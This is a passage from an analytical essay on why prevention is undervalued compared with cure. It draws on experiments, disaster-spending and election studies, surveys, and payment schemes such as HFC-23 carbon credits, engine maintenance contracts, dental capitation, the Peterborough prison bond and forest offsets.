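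Meulman and colleagues acknowledge that comparing programmes directly may have favoured prevention. If so, their result fits those of Corso and Meertens, whose respondents also preferred prevention when they compared it with treatment. The University of Oregon's *Public Health Prevention Survey* describes another study, in which people chose between health policies and gave an avoided death about twice as much weight under a prevention policy as under a treatment policy.

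Other evidence does not fit so well. Meulman and colleagues cite a Canadian choice experiment in which people were less likely to choose prevention than treatment. According to *Willingness to Pay for Health Improvements Using Stated Preferences*, Swedes were less likely to pay anything for prevention than for treatment, but those who would pay offered so much that the average was about 85% higher for prevention. How researchers ask the question probably explains much, but not all, of the disagreement.

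A side-by-side comparison doesn't necessarily show what people really want, either. Many of the Dutch respondents justified their choices with the saying that prevention is better than cure, and Meertens and colleagues suspect that people who compare prevention with cure are partly paying lip service to it. The comparison may help them notice prevention's advantages, or it may just remind them of the saying.

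Managers often judge one person's work at a time, for instance in an annual review. If the same pattern applies to them, a mechanic who repaired six pumps overnight will impress a manager who reads only that mechanic's file, but the manager might prefer a colleague whose pumps never failed if the two files were side by side. This is a guess, because none of these experiments had managers rate mechanics, but it would be easy to test.

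### Whom Granny should thank

Even young children can credit someone for preventing a harm, at least when they can see that the harm was about to happen. In *Whom will Granny thank?*, Bridgers, Yang and colleagues showed 42 children aged three to five a story in which Granny drops two apples that roll off a table. Susie catches one above a rubbish bin, and Annie catches the other above a fruit basket. Both do the same thing and both apples are safe, but Annie's would have landed among the fruit anyway.

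When asked whom Granny would thank, 64% of the children chose Susie. In another version, the objects were crushed cans, which would be harmless in the bin but would dirty the fruit, and 74% chose Annie. About 60% answered correctly both times, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

In *Dropping things*, Rose, Zhang and colleagues tested simpler explanations in experiments with 480 children and 90 adults. Children might, for example, thank whoever catches the object they like best, so in one experiment the researchers had Granny drop two identical objects, such as basketballs, one above a carton of eggs and the other above the bare floor. In the hardest version, the picture showed what was underneath only after the catch, so the children had to work out what would have happened without it. They did better than chance from about age five, and by about seven they were nearly as accurate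 as adults.

Most people can therefore do the calculation behind a difference-based score when the baseline is obvious, as it is when a basketball is falling towards eggs. But in the terms used here, each catch is a rescue event, because the ball is already falling. A friend who moved the eggs before Granny dropped anything would have prevented the harm, and the children would have seen no catch. The children also compared two helpers side by side, which may have made the question easier.

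### Praise and duty

Prevention may also earn little credit because much of it is somebody's duty. People tend to reserve praise for acts that go beyond duty, and to blame those who fail to do their duty. For example, people rarely thank a lift engineer for carrying out a scheduled inspection, but many would blame one who skipped it.

This explains some of the neglect of routine work, but not the preference for cures. Rescuing people is a firefighter's duty, yet firefighters get medals for it. The professor in the Dutch stories had no greater duty to invent a smoking course than an operation, but readers still admired the operation more. Fear of blame could replace the missing praise and keep the engineer inspecting lifts. But somebody has to notice a skipped inspection, and if accidents are rare, that could take years.

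Praising routine prevention might even do harm. People generally expect praise to encourage an act, but when they don't know the local customs, they tend to infer from others' praise that the act is uncommon and not required. A factory that gave prizes for ordinary inspections could lead new staff to think that inspections were optional.

### Supervisors who mark down a justified check

Most of the volunteers in these experiments had nothing at stake, and Meertens and colleagues even assured theirs that nobody would ask them for money. The hypothetical stories also gave volunteers information that people rarely have, such as the size of the risk or the number of lives a course of action would save, and drew their attention to precautions they might otherwise have missed. Such stories can show which details change a judgement, but not how often people overlook prevention altogether or whether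 a manager who admires rescues will cut the budget for inspections. Surveys on disaster spending deal with more familiar dangers, but they too record opinions rather than decisions.

Experiments on auditors come closer to the judgements that managers make at work. Auditors are supposed to question and investigate odd figures, which the profession calls professional scepticism. IFAC's *Research insights auditor professional skepticism part I incentives and time*, from the international accountants' federation, describes a study by Brazel and colleagues of how superiors rated staff who did this. Superiors rewarded auditors who found a misstatement but gave significantly lower ratings to those who found an innocent explanation, even when the superiors had approved the investigation and the auditors had kept them informed throughout.

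An auditor whose check finds nothing is in a similar position to an inspector who finds only sound wiring, although the audit check isn't quite prevention. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, employers pay for results because they can't observe effort. In the audit study, the superiors knew what the auditor had done and had agreed to it, so a lack of information doesn't explain the lower rating. Better records of preventive work may therefore not be enough to make managers value it.

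A replication, *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, found the same pattern, and an attempt to reduce it failed. The replication suggests that cost may be part of the reason, because extra checks typically take an audit over budget, and a superior may forgive the overspending if the checks find a misstatement. The abstract of a later paper, posted by NC State, Brazel's university, calls this an ethical conflict for auditors, since the checks that protect investors can count against the auditor who makes them.

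Rewarding justified checks that find nothing can backfire. *Encouraging skepticism in auditors* (Shipman, 2021) presents three experiments in which auditors who received such a reward became less sceptical on later tasks, even though those tasks contained warning signs. According to the researchers, the auditors saw the reward as a better outcome than they had expected and then became less willing to take risks. Another expensive check that found nothing was presumably one such risk. If this explanation is right, a reward that staff had learned to expect might do less damage.

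## Evidence from elections and opinion surveys

Voters, unlike the volunteers in most of those experiments, decide whether politicians keep their jobs. In American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, the party in power gained votes by helping disaster victims, but apparently not by preparing for disasters. In surveys, though, most Americans say they want the government to put prevention first. Politicians have little reason to spend money on prevention if voters don't care about it, but better publicity could give them a reason if voters do care and just never hear what politicians have done.

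### Votes for relief and votes for preparedness

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results across the roughly 3,100 US counties. Census Bureau records list each item of spending by county and programme, so Healy and Malhotra could sort the programmes into relief and preparedness. Relief included payments to farmers for lost crops and grants for clearing debris. Preparedness included flood control, hurricane planning and training for firefighters, so some of this spending improved rescues instead of preventing harm.

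For each county, they added up the spending in the three years before an election and converted it to

ln(dollars per person + 1)

The logarithm keeps a few counties with very large payments from dominating the results. They then estimated how this measure affected the vote share of the president's party, adjusting for disaster damage, the party's previous result in the county, the county's usual leanings and national conditions in each election year.

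The table shows how many percentage points the party gained when the measure increased by one unit, for example, when spending rose from $1 to about $4.40 per person. The last two rows come from a separate analysis that distinguished payments to individuals from spending on shared needs, such as clearing debris.

| Spending | Gain in vote share | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All relief | 0.45 | 0.13 |
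| All preparedness | −0.14 | 0.10 |
| Relief paid to individuals | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Relief spent on shared needs | −0.05 | 0.16 |

Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 a person gained the incumbent president's party about 0.77 percentage points, and Healy and Malhotra calculate that each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. The effect of preparedness spending was indistinguishable from zero. The upper end of its 95% confidence interval was 0.07, so it is very unlikely that voters rewarded preparedness as much as relief.

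Relief may win fewer votes than it appears to. Counties received about 1.8% more relief for each extra percentage point that the president's party had won there in the previous election. The analysis adjusts for that earlier result, but if the administration also favoured counties where its support was growing, some of the votes credited to relief would have gone to the party anyway.

### Fifteen dollars for one

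Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra examined whether counties that had spent more on preparedness in the previous two election cycles suffered less damage in the next one. A 1% increase in preparedness spending was associated with 0.105% less damage. Nationally, 1% of preparedness spending was $6.7 million and 0.105% of the damage was $49.4 million, so each dollar prevented about $7.37 of damage in a single cycle.

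Flood defences keep working after that, but they wear out, and people value savings less the longer they have to wait for them. With 4% interest and 6% wear a year, the total over all later four-year terms is

7.37 / (1.04<sup>4</sup> × 1.06<sup>4</sup> − 1) ≈ 15

This is the source of the widely repeated claim that $1 of preparedness saves $15. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range from about $3 to $27, though even a $3 return would make preparedness a good investment. It is also an average over past projects, and the next project would probably save less because governments tend to start with the most urgent ones. But the estimate counts only damage to property and crops, so it leaves out any lives saved.

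### Voters who do not care and voters who do not know

Healy and Malhotra concluded that voters "seem interested only in the cure". But a politician gains votes from a levee only if voters know about it, credit the politician for it and care. Suppose a new levee would win over 2 in every 100 voters who knew that the president's administration had paid for it. If one voter in 20 has heard of the levee, and half of those credit the administration, the president's party gains 0.05 percentage points, which would be very hard to tell from zero. The election results would look much the same if everyone knew about the levee and nobody cared, or if voters suspected waste in large prevention budgets, as in Gailmard and Patty's model.

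Some of these possibilities can be tested. Projects that began and ended within one presidential term won no votes, which is evidence against the explanation that voters fail to reward preparedness because a later president is in office when the work is finished. Voters also didn't reward preparedness spending in the year before the election, or especially large projects. Large projects should be easier to notice, so this last result counts somewhat against the idea that voters don't know about the work. Still, a large pumping station outside town can go unnoticed, and Healy and Malhotra had no data on news coverage.

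Voters' different responses to relief and preparedness may also partly reflect a difference between payments to individuals and spending on public works. Relief won votes only when the government paid it to individuals. Clearing debris after a storm won none, even though it is urgent and easy to see. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, so the data can't show whether voters would reward a president who paid households to strengthen their roofs.

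Results from one programme suggest that publicity may matter. In the late 1990s, the Federal Emergency Management Agency's Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders in the planning. The change in vote share from 1996 to 2000 for the Democrats, who held the presidency, was 1.9% higher in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because the agency chose the communities, which may have differed from the rest in other ways.

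### What Americans say they want

In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short object that election results can't reveal whether the public favours prevention, so they surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. The samples were not random, but the researchers weighted the answers to match the population by age, education, income and party.

In 2021, survey respondents rated from 0 to 100 whether they wanted more spending on prevention and on relief, with a reminder that much more spending might mean higher taxes. Prevention averaged 72 and relief 68. When they had to say which should come first, 69% chose prevention and 20% chose relief. Majorities of Republicans, Trump voters and people with little trust in government also put prevention first. In 2023, when Covid-19 was less prominent, the share who put prevention first was about five points lower.

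The gap was much wider when people had to choose, which fits the earlier finding that comparing prevention with cure favours prevention. The wording may also have widened it, since people chose between spending "ahead" and "later", and few like to put off dealing with a disaster. But before the survey distinguished prevention from relief, 30% of respondents had mentioned prevention in their own words and 33% had mentioned relief, so they were not just repeating what the survey had suggested.

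In a newer experiment, *Prevention or relief* (2026), American participants read about a fictional community at risk of flooding and rated either a prevention policy or a relief policy, rather than comparing the two. They did not support relief more than prevention. When the story described the residents as uncooperative with government policies, support for relief fell but support for prevention did not. People may therefore consider whether victims deserve help, but not make the same judgment when the spending protects everyone in advance.

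Gilens and colleagues also tested whether support for prevention would affect votes. Respondents imagined a governor seeking re-election and said how likely they were to vote for her in four cases. In two, she had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more, either on prevention or on relief. In the other two, she had declined to do so. The table gives the average likelihood on a scale from 0 to 100.

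| Type of spending | Governor increased it | Governor did not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 56.9 | 43.9 | 13.0 |
| Relief | 48.3 | 44.6 | 3.7 |

Spending more on prevention gained the governor 3.3 times as much support as spending more on relief, after controlling for whether respondents were asked to imagine having voted for her before. The share who would "definitely" vote for her rose by 9.9 percentage points with more prevention spending and 1.5 points with more relief spending. The result held when the researchers used only the first case each respondent judged.

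The survey shows that many people would reward prevention if they knew about it, but voters rarely know as much as the respondents did. Before answering, respondents had read nine arguments for putting prevention first, including that it saves $15 for every $1 spent, and ten arguments for relief. They also read that relief would cost taxpayers money, and none of them received a cheque. In the county data, only relief paid to individuals won votes. It is therefore possible both that most people prefer a governor who prevents disasters and that people who receive relief payments reward the president who sends them.

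### Votes on prevention itself

Referendums are more convincing because the votes are real and voters can see on the ballot what they would be paying for. Gilens and colleagues found eleven measures on disaster prevention that state legislatures had put to voters between 1990 and 2022. Nine of them (82%) passed, compared with 75% of all measures that legislatures put to voters from 1990 to 2016. The difference means little with only eleven cases, but voters clearly don't reject prevention as a rule.

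Some of the measures were not mainly about prevention. Pennsylvania's paid for volunteer fire and emergency services, and one of Louisiana's let the state draw on a reserve fund to meet its costs from federally declared disasters. Excluding these two and two others that combined prevention with other purposes, six of the remaining seven passed. Legislators may have held back measures they expected voters to reject, although they probably do the same with other referendums.

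The best-documented case is Proposition 1E, a 2006 measure in which Californians approved about $4 billion in bonds for levees and other flood defences. About 60% of likely voters with an opinion had told pollsters they would support it, and 64% voted for it. Gilens and colleagues take the match as a sign that people mean what they say in surveys. Healy and Malhotra attribute the result to Hurricane Katrina, which had flooded New Orleans the year before and was mentioned in the supporters' ballot argument. These interpretations are compatible, since a disaster elsewhere can draw attention to a danger that people are willing to pay to prevent. In Los Angeles County, 67% voted in favour even though most of the money would go elsewhere.

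*Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), a Georgia Tech article about the research, overstates the findings when it says that Americans act on their opinions by voting for candidates who put prevention first. The candidates were hypothetical, and the real votes were on ballot measures. A voter can approve a levee in a referendum and still choose a governor for other reasons.

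### Two readings of 48%

Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. Among those who received no extra information, the median respondent gave 48% to preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino stress that this is significantly below half, and they describe their study as an attempt to explain mass opposition to preparedness. Gilens and colleagues cite the same figure as evidence of mass support, because it is far above the share preparedness actually gets.

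By Bechtel and Mannino's count, the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness, so preparedness received about 3% of the total. The median respondent would have given it about fifteen times that share. For judging whether public opinion keeps preparedness spending low, comparing this preference with actual spending is more useful than comparing it with an even split, since there is no particular reason to think an even split is best. However, the median may overstate support, because people without an opinion may divide the money roughly evenly.

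The two teams also differ in how they describe another survey question, about a dam that would reduce the damage from a flood by $20 million. Gilens and colleagues report that more than 60% of respondents supported the dam, while Bechtel and Mannino find it striking that more than 30% were opposed or indifferent. The dam's cost made little difference to average support, which was 63 on a scale that runs up to 100 when the dam cost $14 million and 68 when it cost $2 million.

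Bechtel and Mannino then tested whether people undervalue preparedness because they don't know how well it works. Some respondents read that more preparedness could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. They gave preparedness an average of $49.7 million, compared with $44.4 million among those who read nothing extra. Ignorance of the benefits explains some of the reluctance, but even a claim of savings this large raised the average by only about $5 million out of $100 million. The experiment didn't test whether voters know what a particular politician has done.

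Respondents who had lived through a disaster also gave no more money to preparedness than others did, whether the researchers measured experience by people's own reports or by county records of damage and injuries. More patient respondents gave more, but only by about two percentage points.

### What legislators believe

Politicians may spend little on prevention because they misjudge what voters want. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) surveyed state legislators and the public for *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*. The public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, but legislators said they were less responsive to attentive voters' wishes on preparedness. According to the 2035 Initiative's policy brief on the study, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators typically think the public cares more about relief.

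According to Gilens and colleagues, people in the same study who learned what their state spent on disasters wanted about six times as much spent on both preparedness and relief. That would greatly increase spending on prevention but leave the balance between the two unchanged. The result doesn't show that people would accept less relief in exchange for more preparedness.

Legislators who misjudge what the public wants can still judge correctly what wins votes. If constituents favour levees but never learn who built them, a legislator can reasonably expect no credit for building one. This expectation can also become self-fulfilling, because it gives the legislator little reason to publicise the levee, so voters don't hear about it.

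News coverage might break this cycle. Gilens and colleagues cite an experiment in which some local officials, chosen at random, learned that a newspaper had covered an infrastructure failure that caused flooding. These officials became more willing to support repairs that required a substantial tax increase. But because the coverage was about a failure, it may have worked by making officials fear blame. Coverage of a levee that held might have less effect.

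### How to tell the explanations apart

Voters' indifference to preparedness now looks like the weakest explanation for why it wins no votes. It doesn't fit the referendums, and it fits the survey answers only if people were badly misreporting their views. Lack of visibility fits both, as well as the tentative evidence from Project Impact, although the finding on large projects is evidence against it. The appeal of cheques could explain why relief wins votes, but not why preparedness wins none.

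Voters may also know about a project without crediting the politician who paid for it. In *Public Attribution of Responsibility for Disaster Preparedness across Three Levels of Government*, Wehde and Nowlin surveyed people along the South Atlantic and Gulf coasts and found that they assigned governments only limited responsibility for hurricane preparedness. Someone who thinks households should prepare for themselves may welcome a new sea wall but not see it as a reason to re-elect the president. Officials' beliefs help explain why governments spend so little, but they affect votes only indirectly, for example by discouraging publicity.

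A field experiment could test these explanations with real votes. Before an election, researchers could find 1,000 precincts where the incumbent had recently paid for a flood defence and randomly divide them into four equal groups. The first group would get no leaflet, the second a leaflet about the defence, the third a leaflet that also named the incumbent who paid for it, and the fourth a leaflet with all this and an estimate of the damage the defence would prevent. If voters only needed to hear about the defence, the incumbent would gain votes in all three groups that got a leaflet. If voters didn't know whom to credit, the incumbent would gain votes only in the third and fourth groups, and if they underestimated the benefits, only in the fourth. If none of the leaflets made any difference, indifference would look much more plausible.

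If the change in the incumbent's vote share typically varies by about 4 percentage points between precincts, 250 precincts in each group would give the researchers roughly an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 1 point. They would also need to send some precincts a leaflet about an unrelated achievement, since any leaflet praising an incumbent might win votes. To test officials' beliefs, they could send the results to a random half of officials in other towns and compare how much each half then spent on prevention.

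## Evidence from contracts that pay for repairs or for results

Contracts state in advance what will be paid for, while researchers usually have to infer what voters reward from election results. The parties to a contract also sometimes change the payment rule. If a factory's waste or a dentist's workload changes as soon as the rule does, the rule is the most likely cause.

### Waste gas worth more than the product

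Factories that make HCFC-22, a refrigerant and a raw material for plastics, also produce a little HFC-23, a waste gas that warms the climate very strongly. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), factories in developing countries could earn one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases, that they kept out of the air. They sold the credits to governments and companies in richer countries, which could then emit one more tonne for each credit. A tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a factory earned 11,700 credits for each tonne it burned.

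Burning the gas cost less than €1 per credit, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*, while the price of a credit peaked above €24 in 2008. By mid-2010 these factories had received 52% of all credits issued, according to *Note on AM0001* by the CDM Methodologies Panel, the scheme's technical advisers.

On paper, this score measured the difference from a baseline in which the gas escaped. Without credits it probably would have escaped, since burning it brought in no other money. But a factory that made more waste also raised its own baseline, so in practice it earned credits for each tonne it burned. The burned gas did no damage itself, but the credits caused damage by letting their buyers emit more in return for the destruction of gas that the factory need not have made.

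The scheme's designers foresaw this and set two limits. A factory could earn credits only on HCFC-22 output up to its highest annual level between 2000 and 2004. Its waste ratio, the tonnes of HFC-23 per tonne of HCFC-22, counted only up to 3% or the factory's lowest yearly ratio from that period, whichever was lower.

In *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), the campaign group Carbon Market Watch examined the monitoring reports of 17 factories that had received credits. Eleven kept their waste ratios at or just above their limits, although most factories' ratios had varied much more before the scheme. Another factory's ratio was below its limit in the first report and above it in every later one. Three factories' ratios moved above and below the limit, so not every manager took advantage of the rule.

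Two factories provided stronger evidence. At each, the waste ratio fell well below the limit during a period when the factory could earn no credits because it had used up its yearly allowance. At the one in Changshu, China, the ratio averaged 1.1% over five months, compared with a limit of 1.64%, while output stayed in its normal range. The Methodologies Panel noted that waste ratios also vary with the catalyst's age and how hard a plant is running. Those factors could explain a fall at one factory, but they are unlikely to have lowered the ratio at both just when the credits stopped.

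Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, also found that factories produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not earn credits for it, and that the scheme's rules seemed to be the main influence on how much HCFC-22 they made. Carbon Market Watch described one factory that made 15 to 20 tonnes a day until it reached its yearly limit, then cut back or shut down until the first day of the next crediting year. The Methodologies Panel counted twelve factories that stopped production when they reached the limit.

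The table shows how many credits came with each tonne of HCFC-22 at different waste ratios, and their value at $10 per credit.

| Waste ratio that counts | Credits per tonne of HCFC-22 | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 3%, the highest the original rule allowed | 351 | $3,510 |
| 1.64%, the limit at Changshu | 192 | $1,920 |
| 1%, under the later rule | 117 | $1,170 |
| 0.2%, Carbon Market Watch's proposal | 23 | $230 |

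In 2008 the price of HCFC-22 in China fell to 8,000 yuan a tonne, or roughly $1,150. At that price, a factory with a ratio of 3% could earn three times as much from burning its waste as from selling its product. The Chinese government took 65% of the credit revenue in tax, but every eligible factory joined.

### What happened when Russia dropped the limits

Russian factories took part in a sister scheme, Joint Implementation, which came closer to an experiment. *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) describes two sites that made both HCFC-22 and another product with a potent waste gas, sulphur hexafluoride. Two projects at these sites initially used the CDM's limits but dropped them in June 2011, applying the change retroactively to the start of 2010. From the second quarter of 2011, waste of both gases jumped to unprecedented levels. A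 third project never had limits, and its waste also rose once it could earn credits.

Most of the increase came from more waste per tonne of product, which growing demand can't explain. Kollmuss and colleagues report that 28 to 33 million credits were excess, or 66% to 79% of those issued for periods without limits. The auditor approved the figures, although some reports showed factories burning more HFC-23 than they had produced.

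So the limits seem to have restrained manufactured harm, even though the Chinese and Mexican factories had found ways to profit within them. The Russian jump also shows how fast factories can respond, since they already had the equipment and only had to change their operating conditions to make more waste.

### Did the extra credits matter for the climate?

Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, argue that the CDM's factories did little damage overall. They studied 12 projects in China and Mexico and compared the excess credits with reductions that earned no credits. Demand for HCFC-22 was growing quickly, but each factory's limits stayed at early-2000s levels. A factory that would have emitted 400 tonnes of HFC-23 in 2012 might have burned all of it and received credits for only 300. Munnings and colleagues conclude that such uncredited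 reductions nearly equalled the excess credits.

This conclusion depends on what the factories would have emitted without the scheme. The projections that Munnings and colleagues used for developing countries in 2013 range from 3,400 tonnes to 17,800, depending mainly on whether factories would have started burning the gas anyway. Even if the totals cancel out, some factories still made waste in order to burn it, and the scheme would have done more for the climate if they hadn't.

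The CDM's board suspended the crediting method in 2010 and adopted a stricter one in November 2011 (UNFCCC, *CDM EB 65 Press Highlights*, 2011). The new method counted waste ratios only up to 1%. Even the Changshu factory had not gone below 1.1%, so producing extra waste per tonne of product no longer earned anything, though producing extra HCFC-22 still earned a much smaller amount. Carbon Market Watch had proposed a 0.2% limit, partly to reduce this remaining incentive, and calculated that a factory with an incinerator already in place would still find burning the waste worthwhile at $1 per credit.

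The European Union, whose companies had been able to use the credits, went further. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 550/2011* (2011) banned the credits from the EU carbon market from 2013, with a short transition for earlier reductions. The European Commission argued that the high returns encouraged factories to produce as much HCFC-22 as the rules allowed, and that the countries concerned could afford to burn the gas themselves. But a ban gives a factory no reason to keep its incinerator running. Munnings and colleagues cite an estimate that the factories would emit the equivalent of 112 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year if they left the scheme.

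Calel's *Perverse incentives under the CDM: a comment* (2011) argues that this dilemma would remain even if the board knew the true baseline. Suppose a factory would emit 100 tonnes without an incinerator and 10 with one, while its owner's next-best business would emit 5. The factory is profitable only if it gets credits. The board would prefer that it never open, and may threaten to refuse credits. But once the factory is running, refusing means emissions of 100 instead of 10, so the board gives in. The owner foresees this and opens the factory. A town that pays a call-out fee for every fire has the same difficulty, because it can't let a house burn to discourage arson.

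Calel's calculation leaves out the buyers, who can use the 90 credits to emit 90 tonnes more. A board that counted those emissions would face a total of 100 tonnes either way and would have no reason to give in. The real board also tightened its rules a few months after Calel predicted that it would struggle to. Still, the argument applies to anyone who pays for repairs out of concern for the victims. Calel suggests that the board should either find a way to bind itself or leave the work to a fund that pays for it directly. If such a fund covered only the cost of burning the gas, nobody would profit from making more.

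### Engines by the hour

An airline can pay its engine supplier for the labour and parts in each repair, or pay a rate for each hour the engine flies and leave the repairs to the supplier. Kim, Cohen and Netessine (2007), in *Performance Contracting in After-Sales Service Supply Chains*, call the second kind performance-based contracting, known in the private sector as "power by the hour".

For example, suppose each overhaul costs the supplier $1.5 million and the airline pays $2 million for it. Better maintenance could reduce the number of overhauls over six years from two to one. Under the repair contract, that would cut the supplier's profit from $1 million to $500,000. If the airline instead pays $250 an hour for 18,000 hours of flying, avoiding one overhaul raises the supplier's profit from $1.5 million to $3 million, minus the cost of the better maintenance.

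The hourly contract could also make engines less reliable. An airline that no longer pays for repairs has less reason to treat its engines gently, and a supplier might save money by skimping on routine work if it expects the contract to end before the engine fails. Theory alone can't establish whether the contract makes engines more or less reliable overall.

In *Impact of Performance-Based Contracting on Product Reliability* (2012), Guajardo, Cohen and colleagues tested this with a major engine manufacturer's records. Airlines had chosen their contracts, which complicates the comparison. If airlines with unreliable engines preferred the hourly rate because it protected them from large bills, engines on that contract would break down more often even if it improved their care. If well-run airlines preferred it, the contract would look more effective than it was.

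Guajardo and colleagues therefore used a two-stage model. The first stage estimates what leads customers to choose one contract over the other, and the second uses those estimates to separate the effect of the contract from differences between the customers who choose each one. They found that reliability was 25–40% higher under the hourly contracts. The pattern was consistent with suppliers scheduling maintenance more often and working more carefully on each visit, as they would if they had to pay for breakdowns themselves.

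This kind of model depends on a factor that affects the choice of contract but is otherwise unrelated to reliability, and researchers can't fully verify that a factor meets that condition. A trial that assigned contracts at random would be more convincing, but few airlines would agree to one. The result also covers only one manufacturer and concerns reliability, not whether customers got better value for money.

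Most suppliers have preferred traditional contracts to performance-based ones because the traditional ones are more lucrative, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Putting Performance-based Contracting to the Test*. The US Defense Department has required performance-based contracts since 2004, paying for the time that equipment such as fighter jets is in use without needing repairs. A large customer can insist on such terms, but a small airline may have to accept whatever contract its supplier prefers.

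### Dentists paid by the patient

A dentist who earns a fee for every filling has a financial reason to do more of them. The ISRCTN registry's *Impact of a change to remuneration on the technical efficiency* (2016), which registers a study of dental pay in Northern Ireland, describes a tendency to over-treat under such fees. The alternative is capitation, a fixed payment for each registered patient. Patients with healthy teeth then need little of the dentist's time, and fillings take up more of it without bringing in extra money.

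Northern Ireland tried capitation in a group of dental practices between 2015 and 2016, then returned them to fees. In *The impact of changing provider remuneration on clinical activity* (2020), Hill and colleagues took the change in these practices and subtracted the change in similar practices that had kept fees throughout, so that a general fall in dental activity would not be mistaken for an effect of capitation.

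According to NIHR, the public body that funded the research, the number of registered patients rose slightly under capitation, while every type of treatment, including fillings and crowns, fell sharply. Income from patient charges also fell. When dentists went back to being paid by fees, everything quickly returned to its earlier level. Dentists varied a lot in how they responded, and patients noticed little difference.

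Patients' teeth can't have improved that much within months and then got worse as soon as the fees returned. The dentists must have been doing unneeded work under fees, putting off needed work under capitation, or both. Treatment counts can't show how much of each there was, because they don't record what each patient needed. Patients' reports can't show it either, because early decay is often painless. But all types of treatment fell, so it is unlikely that dentists cut only the unneeded work.

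Capitation also pays for healthy teeth only indirectly, because the dentist receives the same amount whether or not a patient has decay. The dentist has a financial reason to prevent decay only if they will later have to treat it at their own expense, and a temporary pilot weakens that reason. Suppose a small filling costs the dentist £40 of time now, and leaving the tooth alone leads to £100 of work in three years. A dentist who expects capitation to last and the patient to stay saves money by filling the tooth now, but one who expects fees to return next year can leave it and charge for the larger job later. The pilot may therefore overstate how much permanent capitation would reduce treatment.

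A longer trial could distinguish needed from unneeded treatment if independent dentists examined a random sample of patients before and after the change. If capitation only removed unneeded work, untreated decay would stay at the same level. Payment could then depend partly on the results of those examinations. This would make payment a true state-based score, but the examiners would also have to be paid.

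### A prison bond with a comparison group

The world's first social impact bond was meant to pay for the difference a service made. From 2010, the One Service helped men leaving Peterborough prison in England after sentences of less than a year. GovInsider's *World’s first social impact bond sees results* reports that 17 investors put in £5 million. The UK government's *Peterborough social impact bond background information* explains that the government would repay them only if the men were reconvicted less often than expected. Reconvictions had to fall by 7.5% across the whole pilot or, for an early payment, by 10% in a single group of released prisoners.

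The expected figure came from men released from other prisons over the same period. Assessors used propensity score matching, which estimates from records such as age and past convictions how likely each man was to be in the Peterborough group. They then compared the Peterborough men with men elsewhere who had similar scores. According to the UK government's *Peterborough social impact bond assessment*, the aim was to remove outside influences such as the economy and sentencing policy. A recession that increased crime everywhere, for example, would have raised both groups' figures and left the gap between them roughly the same.

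The first group had 8.4% fewer reconvictions than its comparison group, according to QinetiQ's *Peterborough social impact bond report* (2014). This reduction was too small to trigger the early payment. New assessors who reviewed the method could not reproduce the figure, which suggests that reasonable choices in matching the groups could have moved a result across the threshold. According to Civil Society's *Peterborough social impact bond investors repaid in full* (2017), the final reduction was 9%, and investors got their money back with a return of 3% a year.

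The payment rule left little room for cheating. It counted reconvictions among the prisoners released, so the service could not raise its score by working only with the most promising men and leaving the others out of the figures. It also counted every reconviction rather than only each man's first, so the service still had a reason to help someone who had already been reconvicted.

The result is encouraging for the service but doesn't show that the bond improved it. The same staff might have done equally well with an ordinary grant. To find out, the government would have had to fund similar services at other prisons without tying repayment to results.

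### Forests that may not have been in danger

Forest-protection credits also pay for a difference, but their baseline is usually a forecast. Project developers predict how much forest an area would lose without protection, and later sell credits for the gap between the prediction and the actual loss. *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) checked 26 such projects in six countries on three continents.

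For each project, they built a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of unprotected areas whose combined forest loss closely matched the project area's before the project began. If the match was good, later losses in the mixture show roughly what would have happened without protection. Suppose a project forecast a loss of 10,000 hectares and its area lost 4,000, so it claimed to have saved 6,000. If the synthetic control lost 4,500, the project saved only about 500.

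West and colleagues found that most projects had not significantly reduced deforestation, and that the others had reduced it by much less than claimed. According to Mongabay's *REDD projects falling far short of claimed carbon cuts, study finds* (2023), the researchers focused on 18 projects with enough public information about their baselines. Only about 6% of the credits expected from these projects corresponded to real reductions.

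Some of this may be honest error, since nobody can predict crop prices or a change of government ten years ahead, and a forecast of rapid clearing may have been reasonable when a project started. But honest errors should go in both directions, and these mostly favoured the sellers. A developer gains from choosing the highest forecast of clearing the rules permit, and from picking land that nobody was about to clear.

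Verra, which sets the standard for many of these credits, questioned the study's methods but accepted that there was room for improvement, according to Third World Network, an advocacy group. In November 2023 Verra published new rules under which it manages baseline-setting itself. This should stop developers from choosing their own forecasts, though they can still choose which forests to enrol. The scientists Julia Jones and Simon Lewis warned in a commentary quoted by Mongabay that worthless credits could also reduce funding for useful projects, because companies that fear accusations of greenwashing may stop buying credits.

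### What it costs to stop counting repairs

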